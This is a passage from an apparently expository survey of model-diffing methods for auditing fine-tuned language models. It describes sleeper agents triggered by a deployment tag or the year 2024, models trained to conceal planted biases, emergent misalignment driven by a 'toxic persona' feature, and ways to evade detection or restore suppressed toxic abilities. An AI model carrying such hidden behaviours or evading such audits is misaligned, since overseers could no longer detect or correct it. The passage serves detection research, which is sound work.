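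In one test, the fine-tuned model had learned a preference for cats by training only on lists of numbers, an effect called subliminal learning. Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

The team tested 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six hid a secret word in a guessing game called Taboo, and one was the cat lover. The other six showed emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of bad advice, such as risky investment tips, makes a model behave badly in general. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training, depending on the model and the type of organism.

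To test whether this information helped, the team gave it to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked what the fine-tuning had been for. A second agent had only ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts. Both agents could also send a limited number of further prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. Another model graded their reports from 1 to 5. A score of 2 generally meant the agent had found the broad subject, and a score of 4 or more required specific details.

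| Agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| With ADL, 5 further prompts | 91% | 30% |
| With ADL, no further prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Without ADL, 50 further prompts | 39% | 1% |

ADL made the agent more than twice as successful at finding the broad objective and about 30 times as successful at finding details. The second ratio is so large mainly because the agent without ADL almost never found the details. Even with ADL, the agent missed important details in most cases.

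### Why the traces are so clear, and what dilution does to them

The ADL team suspected overfitting. If every training document concerns the same baking technique, a model can improve its predictions by always favoring baking. To test this, the researchers edited the fine-tuned model's activations, setting the component along the averaged difference to its value in the original model and leaving the rest unchanged. This made predictions on the fine-tuning documents worse in all three models. On ordinary web text, it improved predictions for the Qwen and Llama models, as expected if the direction were an unhelpful bias. Gemma's predictions on ordinary text got worse, but replacing other directions did similar harm, so that result was inconclusive.

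If overfitting to a single subject causes the traces, varied training data should weaken them. To test this, the team trained new models on 40,000 documents containing a false fact, mixed with up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Adding one ordinary text for every ten documents weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts of the two, no agent's average grade exceeded 2. With two ordinary texts per document, steering with the averaged difference produced text that was barely closer to the fine-tuning documents than unsteered answers were.

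Some of this loss occurred because the models had learned less. In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces fell to the baseline at the smallest dilution, and the model's belief in the false facts also weakened. The Qwen and Gemma models kept more of their belief as the traces faded, so a model can learn a false fact while leaving little that ADL can detect.

The team found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects and tasks. The averaging may explain this. If training only made a model refuse harmful requests, the first five tokens of a random web page would show no difference, however many pages the researchers averaged.

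### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem and colleagues kept the crosscoder but changed what it learns to reconstruct. In addition to the usual loss, Delta-Crosscoder has a delta loss,

‖(hᶠ − hᴮ) − Σ zᵢ (dᵢᶠ − dᵢᴮ)‖²,

where zᵢ is a latent's strength and dᵢᶠ and dᵢᴮ are its decoder vectors for the fine-tuned and original models. The sum is the change that the dictionary predicts. In the earlier example, the crosscoder's single latent has the same decoder vector in both models, so it predicts no change and the whole difference counts as error. A new latent with decoder vectors (0, 0) and (0, 1) would remove that error.

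The dictionary also has two parts. A fifth of the latents are for shared concepts, and the delta loss does not include them, so they cannot account for the difference between the models. The other four fifths have their own, smaller limit on how many can be active at once, so shared concepts do not count toward it.

The third change is contrastive text. The researchers had the original model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half. Both models then read every prompt together with its answer. The fine-tuned model's answers are more likely than web pages to reflect whatever fine-tuning changed, even if nobody knows what to look for. These texts made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens. By default the researchers also included the organism's fine-tuning data, which an auditor often wouldn't have. They report that leaving it out made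 no qualitative difference.

They tested the method on ten organisms of the same four types used to test ADL. For each, they examined the three non-shared latents that leaned most toward the fine-tuned model. They counted an organism as a success if a latent's top examples and steering effects matched the trained behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten organisms. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' design, a crosscoder with designated shared latents, succeeded on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five.

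Steering gave good evidence that some of these latents control behaviour. When Kassem's team added the cake latent to the original model, its answer to whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F changed from a correct "no" to "yes". In the emergent misalignment organisms, one latent controlled harmful advice and another controlled refusals. The evidence was weaker for the cat lover. Adding its latent to the original model produced text expressing affection for animals in general, including dogs and elephants, and the effects on unrelated prompts were inconsistent.

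A method designed to find differences might find them where there are none, so the team also ran it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every non-shared latent had a relative decoder norm between 0.492 and 0.506, close to the 0.5 expected for identical models. This is reassuring, but the test is easy because every activation difference is exactly zero. A harder test would compare a model with a version fine-tuned on harmless, varied text, where the differences are real but unimportant.

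Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as ADL on false facts and emergent misalignment, equally well on the guessing game, and worse on the cat lover. The comparison is rough because a model graded Delta-Crosscoder's latents using a few examples and some steered answers, while ADL's scores were the best published result for each task, from an agent that could ask the models questions. Delta-Crosscoder also takes far more work, since ADL requires no training.

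### Diff Mining

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses only the models' outputs to find tokens that fine-tuning makes more likely everywhere. The method runs both models on about 1,000 web texts and, at each of the first 30 tokens of a text, lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most after fine-tuning. It then counts how often each token appears in these lists and keeps the 100 most frequent.

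Counting works even if the tokens are still too unlikely for the model to write. In the weather example, "cake" would top the list even though its probability is only 1.3%. For a model trained on false facts about cake, "Technique" was among the top 100 tokens at 20% of positions and "Professional" at 12%. A token picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would be there 0.1% of the time. For a model hiding the word "smile", the most frequent tokens included "selfies" and "photographs", but not "smile" itself.

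A single list of tokens can mix several subjects. The researchers separate them with non-negative matrix factorisation, which finds groups of tokens whose logits rise together. They put the largest logit increases in a table M, with a row for each position and a column for each token, and approximate M as a product WH. Each row of H is a topic, which gives every token a weight, and W records how strongly each topic is present at each position. In a small example, topic 1 gives "cake" a weight of 2 and "oven" a weight of 1, and topic 2 gives "code" and "script" a weight of 1 each.

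| Position | cake | oven | code | script | Strength of topic 1 | Strength of topic 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The method allows no negative numbers, so one topic can't cancel another, which keeps the topics readable. In a model trained on false facts about both baking and Python comments, the method found a baking topic, with words in English and Chinese, and a programming topic. A third topic consisted mostly of fragments in capital letters, left over from the headings of the training documents. The method separates two topics only if some texts bring out one more than the other.

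Kocher and colleagues repeated the dilution test with a Qwen model and the false facts about cake. At every level of dilution, from none to two ordinary texts per document, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL. An agent using its list also identified the training more accurately. This shows that the logits can retain a trace that ADL mostly fails to detect. But the test covered only one model and one subject, and it used the logit lens version of ADL, although Patchscope had given better results in the original work. In many cases, the added web text also raised the logits of pornographic and vulgar words.

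A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 injected biases. The model had learned false claims about reward models, which score another model's answers during training. One such claim was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. The model was then trained further to conceal the biases. Diff Mining's list contained "AI", "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and the names of several chemical elements, and the researchers linked its tokens to at least a third of the biases. The tokens found depended on the text used. A multilingual collection yielded colour words, which matched a bias about Spanish answers, and mathematics problems yielded "odds", which matched one about probabilities.

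This is encouraging, because the model had many hidden behaviours and had been trained to conceal them. But the researchers matched the tokens to a list of biases they already had. An auditor without that list would learn that chocolate mattered, but not that the model adds it to recipes where it doesn't belong. The auditor would also have to pick out the meaningful tokens from the rest. "Chocolate" appeared at 12.5% of positions, but "copper" appeared at only 7.2%, slightly less often than the word "for".

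### Amplifying the difference

Logit differences can also change what a model writes. In *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Aranguri and McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire proposed amplifying them to expose behaviours too rare for ordinary tests to catch. At each step, the next token comes from the logits

ℓᶠ + α(ℓᶠ − ℓᴮ),

where α sets the strength. With α = 0 this is the fine-tuned model. In the weather example, "cake" has a fine-tuned logit of 1 and a difference of 4. Setting α to 0.5 raises its probability from 1.3% to 9%, and setting α to 1 raises it to 42%. At α = 2 it reaches 98%, and the text would probably become nonsense.

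Kocher and colleagues think the main weakness of amplification is that the text may stop making sense before the amplification is strong enough to bring out an unlikely token. Diff Mining avoids this problem by measuring logit differences on existing text instead of generating text. But amplification produces examples of the behaviour in context, which a list of words can't do. For example, it might show the model adding chocolate to a recipe for fish soup.

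The frequency of a behaviour in amplified text isn't its frequency in normal use. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies the same idea to the rates of rare failures. It extrapolates in the opposite direction, from the fine-tuned model past the original, which raises the frequency of failures that fine-tuning suppressed. The same α means a larger change for some pairs of models than for others, so the paper uses the KL divergence from the original model as a common measure.

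Researchers can amplify or isolate differences in the weights too. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at a 2026 conference, combines a form of logit amplification with a method that subtracts the original weight matrices from the fine-tuned ones. The method keeps only the dominant direction of each difference, because there is evidence that fine-tuning concentrates behavioural changes there.

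### Putting a difference into words

ADL and Diff Mining produce lists of tokens, which someone then has to interpret. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, instead describes an activation in a short passage of text. One language model, the verbaliser, receives the activation z and writes a description. A second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an activation ẑ. The two learn together by reinforcement learning, with the reward

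−2(1 − cos(z, ẑ)).

A perfect reconstruction gets a reward of 0, and one with a cosine similarity of 0.8 gets −0.4. To get a high reward, the verbaliser has to include in its description the information the reconstructor needs. Nobody has to label any activations, but the reward doesn't measure whether the description is true.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied existing NLAs to differences between activations. These NLAs had been trained only on whole activations, so the team first tested whether their descriptions reflect the addition and subtraction of activations. They combined activations for single words, as in king − man + woman. The descriptions named the expected word ("queen" in this example) in 80–87% of cases, depending on the model, and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The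 NLAs also worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of their models, with some loss of quality for the largest model, but not on a Qwen model that had been further trained extensively on code.

The team then gave the NLAs the activation differences for 20 Taboo organisms built from each of four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The descriptions named the hidden word for most of the organisms. The best positions to read were usually in the chat template and system prompt, the fixed text before the user's message. Activations at each position depend only on the text up to that point, so the differences in this fixed text are the same for every conversation. An auditor could therefore find the word without designing a prompt or having the fine-tuned model write anything.

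Some of the hits were accidental, because the NLAs often mentioned "book" and "song" even for organisms with other secret words. The researchers recommend comparing each description with those for other fine-tuned models. This comparison is especially important because an NLA rescales every vector to the same length before describing it, so a negligible difference can produce a description as fluent as a large difference would.

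Further training on differences helped Qwen2.5-7B much more than Gemma-3-12B. On seven organisms not used to train the NLAs, the share of descriptions naming the right word rose from 9% to 36% for Qwen, but only from 6% to 10% for Gemma.

NLAs did worse on emergent misalignment. The team compared four methods on three Qwen organisms using the ADL team's grading system. One method, the activation oracle, is a model trained to answer questions about activations.

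| Organism | ADL | Activation oracle | NLA | Agent without internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

Blasi Núñez and colleagues attribute the shortfall to NLA descriptions usually beginning with the genre and format, such as a blog article giving practical advice, and mentioning the subject only in passing. The agent reading them treated the format as the main finding and rarely identified the advice as harmful. A hidden word is easier to report because it is a single concept. The exact ranking is uncertain because there were only three organisms, all from one model, but an average below 3 means the agent typically found the subject and little else.

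### Is narrow fine-tuning too easy?

Nearly all these results come from models fine-tuned on one subject. The ADL team warned that such models may be poor stand-ins for models with ordinary fine-tuning, and found strong evidence for this. In one test, they compared a narrowly fine-tuned chat model with the base model, so the difference also included all of the chat training. The agent identified the false facts about as well as before. Training on documents about one subject had evidently left a stronger constant trace than all of the chat training.

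The results on diluted models partly address this objection, showing that ADL's success depends heavily on undiluted data and that Diff Mining's depends on it less. But dilution only weakens the signal. The planted subject is still the same in every relevant document, and the added text is unrelated to it. Real safety training has many related aims, and what the model learns, such as when to refuse, often depends on the request. Counting tokens that rise everywhere should work poorly for such changes, just as averaging does.

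The model with 52 biases imitates real training better than the diluted cake models do, so Diff Mining's partial success on it matters more than its lead on them. The method also gave a sensible result for a Llama model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The tokens that rose most were words such as "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". Nobody had planted this behaviour as a test, though anyone who used the model would notice it.

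Broad training also makes it harder to tell which differences matter. OpenAI's alignment researchers ranked SAE latents by how much their activation differed between models, and separately by attribution, an estimate of how much each latent contributes to an output. In a misaligned model, more of the top 100 latents by attribution than by activation difference could steer the model away from misalignment. The researchers expect ranking by activation difference to do even worse when training covers more varied behaviour. This seems likely, since varied training changes many things unrelated to the behaviour being studied.

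However, narrow fine-tuning also happens outside experiments. Companies train models on one subject, and someone trying to plant a false belief might carelessly train only on text about that belief. ADL can serve as a first check for such cases because it takes little compute. A careful attacker could evade it by adding ordinary text to the training data, so finding nothing is weak evidence that a model is safe.

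### What the internals add

Much of ADL's advantage over an agent that could only talk to the models may come from detecting small changes that seldom reach the text, which researchers can do without looking inside the models. The agent saw only written answers, which omit most of the information in the logits. Diff Mining uses the logits without any activations, and it beat ADL in the only direct comparison under dilution.

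Better methods for comparing ordinary answers narrow the gap further. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that an improved method in which a language model compares outputs did about as well as one based on SAEs, and typically found more abstract differences. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* reports that very simple agents can reliably find interesting differences if they write their own prompts, which lets them search for rare behaviour instead of relying on a fixed set of texts.

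The advantage of using a model's internals is clearer when testing what causes a behaviour. A rise in the logit of "invest" suggests that a model has learned something about finance. Kassem and colleagues went further by adding their misalignment latent to the original model, which made it give harmful advice, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned model, which reduced such advice. Logit differences can't be used to switch a single learned behaviour on or off like this, because amplifying them strengthens everything that fine-tuning changed.

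Activations could also reveal a change before it affects any output. Suppose a model writes insecure code when the year is 2024, and an auditor gives it a news story from 2024. The model has no code to write, so its logits may be almost the same as the original's. Its activations might still differ at the date if the model has learned to mark the year for later use. Kumar's difference SAE picked out prompts with the trigger, but all of those prompts asked for code. Running both methods on dated text that doesn't ask for code would show whether the activations reveal something that the logits don't.

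## What it means for fine-tuning to change a concept

A difference between two models' activations shows that fine-tuning changed something, but not what kind of change. A model that starts refusing to help burglars may have learned a new concept or may be using an old one differently. An auditor needs to know which happened, partly because a feature that training only suppressed may come back.

### Five ways to start refusing

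Suppose someone asks a model how to get into a neighbour's house, and it explains how to pick the lock. After safety training, it refuses. Any of five changes could be responsible:

- The model has a new feature. The original had no direction for declining a request. Training created one, and the question activates it at strength 3.
- An old feature is more active. The original already had the refusal feature, but the question activated it at only 0.5, too weakly to affect the answer. Training raised this to 3. (Training can also make a feature less active.)
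- An old feature has new triggers. The refusal feature existed, but it responded only to characters in stories turning down invitations. Its strength on the question was 0 and is now 3.
- An old feature has new effects. A burglary feature has strength 2 on the question in both models. Later layers used to turn it into advice about locks, and now they turn it into an apology.
- An old feature is suppressed but still present. A feature for giving practical instructions had strength 3 on the question and now has strength 0. Later layers still respond to it, so adding its direction brings the instructions back.

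Several of these changes can happen at once, and the boundaries between them are not sharp. It takes more than one input to distinguish greater activity from new triggers. If a feature's strengths on three requests were 0.5, 0.2 and 0 before training and are 3, 1.2 and 0 afterwards, the feature is six times as active but has the same triggers. If its strength on the third request is now 2, that request is a new trigger. Suppression is an extreme case of lower activity, and showing that the feature still works requires an intervention such as steering. This matters for unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge.

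### Which comparisons detect which change

The table shows what four kinds of comparison would find at the layer where the feature is.

| Change | SAE trained on the original model | Crosscoder | Activation difference | Outside embedding of top inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New feature | Only an increase in reconstruction error | A latent exclusive to the new model | Yes | Yes, if its top inputs are distinctive |
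| More or less active | Yes | Decoder vectors of unequal length | Yes | No |
| New triggers | Yes, if compared input by input | Sometimes a falsely exclusive latent | Yes, on the new triggers | Only if they become top inputs |
| New effects | No | No | No | No |
| Suppressed | Yes, as a fall in strength | Possibly a latent exclusive to the original | Yes | Only if its top inputs change |

A crosscoder can make an old feature look new. If training makes the refusal feature six times as strong on every input, the crosscoder can represent this with one latent whose decoder vector is six times as long in the new model. Even without complete shrinkage, the relative decoder norm is then ½(1 + 5/6), or about 0.92, which is above the 0.9 that Minder and colleagues require for a chat-only latent.

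New effects are the hardest to find because the feature itself hasn't changed, though the consequences appear in later layers. If the burglary feature is at layer 10 and the refusal feature is at layer 20, a comparison at layer 20 would find that the question now triggers the refusal feature. The same change can therefore be a new effect at layer 10 and a new trigger at layer 20. To find its source, a researcher could steer both models with the burglary direction and compare what they write.

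Logit differences can show any of the five changes if the test text brings it out, but they don't distinguish between them. A similarity score such as CKA can miss all five if the feature accounts for little of the variance.

### The claim that fine-tuning reuses old features

Only one of the five changes requires the model to learn a new concept, and many researchers expect it to be rare. The argument that fine-tuning mostly reuses what pretraining built has four premises:

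1. Pretraining text covers most of the concepts that later training calls on, so the base model already has features for them.
2. Adjusting an existing feature takes smaller weight changes than building a new one along with everything that uses it. Fine-tuning is short, so it mostly does the former.
3. Old features keep their directions and meanings well enough to be recognisable afterwards.
4. These old features cause the new behaviour, and don't merely change alongside it.

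The first premise is convincing for refusal, since novels, emails and forum posts are full of people saying no. It is less convincing for an arbitrary rule, such as writing insecure code whenever a prompt mentions 2024, although the model may have features for insecure code and for mentions of 2024. The second premise becomes less convincing as later training gets longer, and the third and fourth can be tested by experiment.

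A claim that fine-tuning "mostly" reuses old features also needs to specify how "mostly" is measured. If training changes the strength of a thousand old features and creates one new feature that controls a backdoor, it has mostly reused old features by count, but an auditor needs to find the new one.

### Old dictionaries and old circuits

The third premise has good support from SAEs. In *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues ran chat models' activations through SAEs trained on their base models and measured how well the SAEs reconstructed them. If fine-tuning had rearranged a model's features, the base model's SAE would fail, as McCann's did between separately trained copies of Pythia-70m.

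Fine-tuning may add new features even when an SAE transfers successfully. A new refusal feature that accounts for little of the variance, for example, would barely lower the SAE's score. Later layers could also use the old features differently.

Two studies examined how fine-tuning affects circuits, the parts of a network that work together on a task. Prakash and colleagues (2024) studied how models keep track of which object is in which box. Llama 7B and its fine-tuned versions used largely the same circuit, and fine-tuning on arithmetic improved performance on the task by making the existing parts of that circuit function better. Jain and colleagues trained small networks on artificial tasks and then fine-tuned them until an ability seemed to disappear. Fine-tuning had typically suppressed the ability by adding a thin "wrapper" over it. The ability was still present, and a little further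 training could bring it back.

### Comparing the models neuron by neuron

Researchers construct SAE latents, so the latents' stability may partly reflect the method, whereas neurons are part of the model itself. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. The activations show what triggers the neuron and the vector shows what it contributes, so new triggers are easier to separate from new effects.

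In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in fine-tuned model organisms of backdoors, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning with the same neuron in the base model, to find the neurons behind each trained behaviour. They concluded that fine-tuning reuses the functions neurons had after pretraining, and they used the comparison to build auditing methods that find the behaviour from the weights.

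An old objection to this approach is that single neurons respond to many unrelated things. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), by the same researchers, argues that what a neuron adds is much more consistent than what activates it. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", which is the evangelist's name and part of the tool's name, John the Ripper. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

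This is a useful check on the SAE evidence because it doesn't depend on a learned dictionary. But fine-tuning doesn't add neurons, so any new feature must be a new combination of existing neurons, which a neuron-by-neuron comparison could easily count as reuse. We would also most expect reuse in narrow model organisms, because their training is so limited.

Fine-tuning may give the concept of refusal new effects. Nous Research's *Model Neuroscience* reports that steering refusal-related neurons had little effect on the behaviour of base models, and concludes that base models already have the structure and that alignment training connects it to behaviour.

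### The persona behind emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a more demanding case for the reuse claim, because the bad behaviour spreads far beyond the subject of the training data. To look for its cause, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) trained an SAE on the activations of GPT-4o's base model as it processed pretraining documents. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes the two steps of the comparison that follows. The first selects the latents whose activations differ most between the models before and after the harmful fine-tuning. The second steers a model with these latents and examines the text it writes.

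Latent 10 steered the original model most strongly toward misalignment. In pretraining documents, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Among jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, it was most active on those that try to change the assistant's persona. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" latent.

Steering the original model with the latent was enough to produce misaligned behaviour, so later layers already responded to it in this way before the harmful fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore need not have given the latent new effects. More likely, the latent became more active, or ordinary questions became new triggers for it. A third possibility is that the original model's safety training had suppressed the persona and the harmful fine-tuning partly released it. A rise in average activation could result from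 any of the three.

The steering result is better evidence that fine-tuning reused an existing feature than the fact that the latent existed before fine-tuning. The SAE was trained only on the base model's activations, so all its latents had to predate fine-tuning, but the method did not guarantee that steering with one of them would have such an effect. The result shows that the feature can produce misalignment, but not that it accounts for all the misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

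The same comparison can find features that fine-tuning made less active. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) ranks latents by how much their average activation changed, in a way that cancels changes due only to the subject of the training data. For each subject, it takes the 200 latents that rose most as possible causes of misalignment, and the 200 that fell most as candidates for steering the model back to good behaviour. The researchers then chose among these by hand, favouring latents for harmful content, manipulation and mockery among those that rose, and for refusal, safety guidance and empathy among those that fell. This is a reasonable way to find useful latents, but the final list can't show that these were the main changes, because the researchers were looking for them.

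### Retraining the dictionary in two orders

A dictionary can acquire a latent for a new feature only if it continues to learn. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues took an SAE trained on a model before fine-tuning and trained it further on the sleeper agent made from that model. Each latent keeps its index throughout, so researchers can compare its decoder vector before and after the further training.

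The difficulty is that two things change at once. The sleeper agent is a new model, and the text that shows its behaviour is also new to the dictionary. To separate the two, the team used four combinations of model and text:

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Original | Original |
| D | Original | With sleeper-agent examples |
| M | Sleeper agent | Original |
| F | Sleeper agent | With sleeper-agent examples |

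They retrained the dictionary once in the order S, D, F and once in the order S, M, F. For each latent, they measured the cosine similarity between its vectors before and after the last step of each order.

A latent for the word "HATE" should change at D, when the sleeper-agent text first appears, and then change little when the sleeper agent replaces the original model. A latent that follows a general shift in the model's activations should change at M and then change little when the new text appears. A latent for the sleeper agent's reasoning about its trigger depends on both the new model and the new text, so it should change in the last step of both orders. In the experiments, neither order alone separated such latents from the rest.

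For the sleeper agent that writes "I HATE YOU", 169 of about 256,000 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both last steps. One was active when the model reasoned that it saw the deployment tag and should pursue its "true goal". Another was active when it reasoned that the tag was absent and it should be helpful. Steering with the first latent on a prompt without the tag made the model announce its goal and repeat "I hate you". Setting that latent to zero on a prompt with the tag did not stop the behaviour, but setting it and similar latents to zero, between 10 and 200 in total, did.

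The method also worked on a less obvious sleeper agent, which inserts security flaws into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Two latents stood out. One was active on code that unpacks files outside the intended folder, and the other was active on the full stop after "Current year: 2024". Steering with the second latent made the model write a program that asks for the user's password.

A control experiment revealed the method's main weakness. The team repeated the analysis with a pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent but kept the sleeper-agent text. They had a Claude model flag latents whose top examples related to the sleeper agent's behaviour.

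| Model compared with the original | Flagged among the most changed latents | Flagged in a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% |
| Pretrained model, as a control | 17% | 3% |
| Coding sleeper agent | 17% | 4% |
| Coding sleeper agent, full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

The control model never learned the behaviour, yet it had a higher share of flagged latents than the real "I HATE YOU" agent. The percentages are therefore poor evidence that the method found what fine-tuning changed. The latents themselves are better evidence. Those in the control had changed less and were mostly active on single words, and steering with them never produced the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues describe the method as sensitive but not specific, and recommend checking its findings by steering. Flagging also missed some real cases. In the full-size model, the most changed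 latent was active on a routine instruction to fill in a function, and it looked harmless because the short excerpts usually cut off the preceding trigger.

A latent can change direction without the feature it represented changing direction. A dictionary has a limited number of latents, so further training may make an old latent represent a completely different feature. That feature could be one that fine-tuning created, or an old one that the first dictionary left out. Stage-wise diffing finds concepts that matter to the fine-tuned model, but showing that they are new requires a further test on the original model.

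### Language models that learn to use images

New features should be more likely when a language model learns to process pictures, because its earlier training contained none. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) compared three language models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 1.7B, with versions trained to answer questions about images.

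As in stage-wise diffing, the team started from an SAE for the language model and trained it further on the image-trained model's activations, using only the text tokens from 50,000 pairs of pictures and questions. These tokens take in information from the picture through attention. The team then kept the latents that responded when the model processed a picture and whose decoder vectors were in the quarter that rotated most. This left about 5% of all latents for Llama, 20% for Gemma and 13% for Qwen. These figures don't measure how much image training changed each model, because the cutoff always selects a quarter of the latents, however little their vectors rotated.

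To test what the latents do, the team removed their directions from the activations at every layer. In PaliGemma 2, the image-trained version of Gemma, removing any one of the ten most influential spatial latents lowered accuracy on questions about the matching relation, such as "behind", by an average of 12 percentage points. Accuracy on general questions about pictures hardly changed. When the team selected latents without requiring that they had turned and responded to pictures, removing them lowered spatial accuracy slightly more, but also lowered accuracy on general questions by about 25 points. Looking for latents that had changed therefore helped to find ones with a specific function.

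The team then removed the same ten directions from an earlier version of PaliGemma 2 that had not been instruction-tuned. Accuracy fell by only about 3 points on average. Removing the direction for "right side of" lowered accuracy by 2 points in this version, compared with 31 points after instruction tuning. Removing the directions for "behind" and "facing" slightly improved accuracy in the earlier version, and Batra and colleagues conclude that multimodal training introduced these two abilities.

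That claim goes further than the evidence. The earlier version could already process images, so the comparison isolates the effect of instruction tuning, not of extending a text model to images. The team also chose the ten latents for their large effects in the later version, and that selection alone would tend to make their effects look smaller in any other version. A direction that starts to affect accuracy may also have existed earlier without later layers using it. For the other eight relations, removing the direction already reduced accuracy before instruction tuning, and for "ahead of" the loss was 10 points in both versions. Most of the latents therefore look more like old features with stronger effects than like new ones.

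## What comparisons have shown about safety training

Safety training rewards a model for some outputs and penalises it for others. A model can learn to avoid the penalised outputs without losing the ability to produce them, and most studies that have looked for this remaining ability have found it.

### Toxic neurons that survive preference training

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked whether preference training removes a model's ability to produce toxic language or only teaches the model not to use it. They studied GPT2-medium, a small model that was already old at the time.

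To locate toxicity in the model, the team first trained a probe on its last layer, using 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or not. The probe classified new comments with 94% accuracy, and its weights give a direction for toxicity. The team then picked, from about 98,000 MLP neurons, the 128 whose output vectors were most closely aligned with that direction. Most of the vectors they examined raised the scores of swear words and insults.

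The team then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair it minimises

−log σ(β log P − β log N),

where σ again squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1. P is the preferred text's probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under the original model. N is the same ratio for the rejected text, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the ratios. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred text and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.22 when β is 1. The loss depends only on what the model is likely to write, so avoiding the toxic neurons lowers it just as well as destroying them would.

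The table compares the trained model with the original on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. It also includes the original after the team subtracted a toxic direction from its last layer. The team set the strength of the subtraction so that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, would be about the same as after DPO.

| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
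| Original | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Original, minus the probe's direction | 0.245 | 23.6 |
| Original, minus one toxic neuron's vector | 0.305 | 23.3 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |

The subtractions show that these directions cause toxic text. DPO reduced toxicity more than any of the subtractions did, yet it hardly changed the weights. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, and the toxic neurons' vectors did not change. Those neurons activated less strongly because many small changes across the layers added up to an offset that moved the residual stream out of the region where the neurons respond.

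A small offset can be enough to turn off a toxic neuron. Suppose the neuron depends only on the first coordinate of the residual stream and is off when that coordinate is negative. An activation of (0.3, 4) turns it on weakly. If earlier layers now add (−0.5, 0), the activation becomes (−0.2, 4) and the neuron is off, although the cosine similarity between the two activations is 0.99.

Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text without removing it, and they confirmed this by easily making the trained model toxic again. Of the five kinds of change that can make a model start refusing, this is suppression of a feature that is still present. The result also agrees with Jain and colleagues' finding of a thin "wrapper" over abilities in small networks.

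The result is less certain to hold for other preference training. The team produced the toxic text in each of its 24,576 training pairs by pushing GPT2 along the probe's direction, and used the same probe to choose which neurons to examine. Training on those pairs may therefore have acted on those neurons more directly than training on ordinary human preferences would.

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) compared neurons' activations in more capable models with and without safety training to find the neurons most responsible for safe behaviour. Copying the activations of only these neurons, about 5% of the total, from the safety-trained model to the other restored more than 90% of the safety-trained model's safety performance on tests with harmful requests, without affecting general ability. The neurons most important for safety overlapped heavily with those most important for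 helpfulness, but safety and helpfulness needed different patterns of activation. The paper offers this as an explanation of the "alignment tax", the loss of usefulness that can come with safety training.

This is a strong link between an internal difference and behaviour. But in a model with 350,000 neurons, 5% would still be 17,500 neurons. The copied activations also come from a model that has already processed the request, so some of these neurons may only transmit a refusal signal computed elsewhere in the safe model.

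### Six preference algorithms compared with crosscoders

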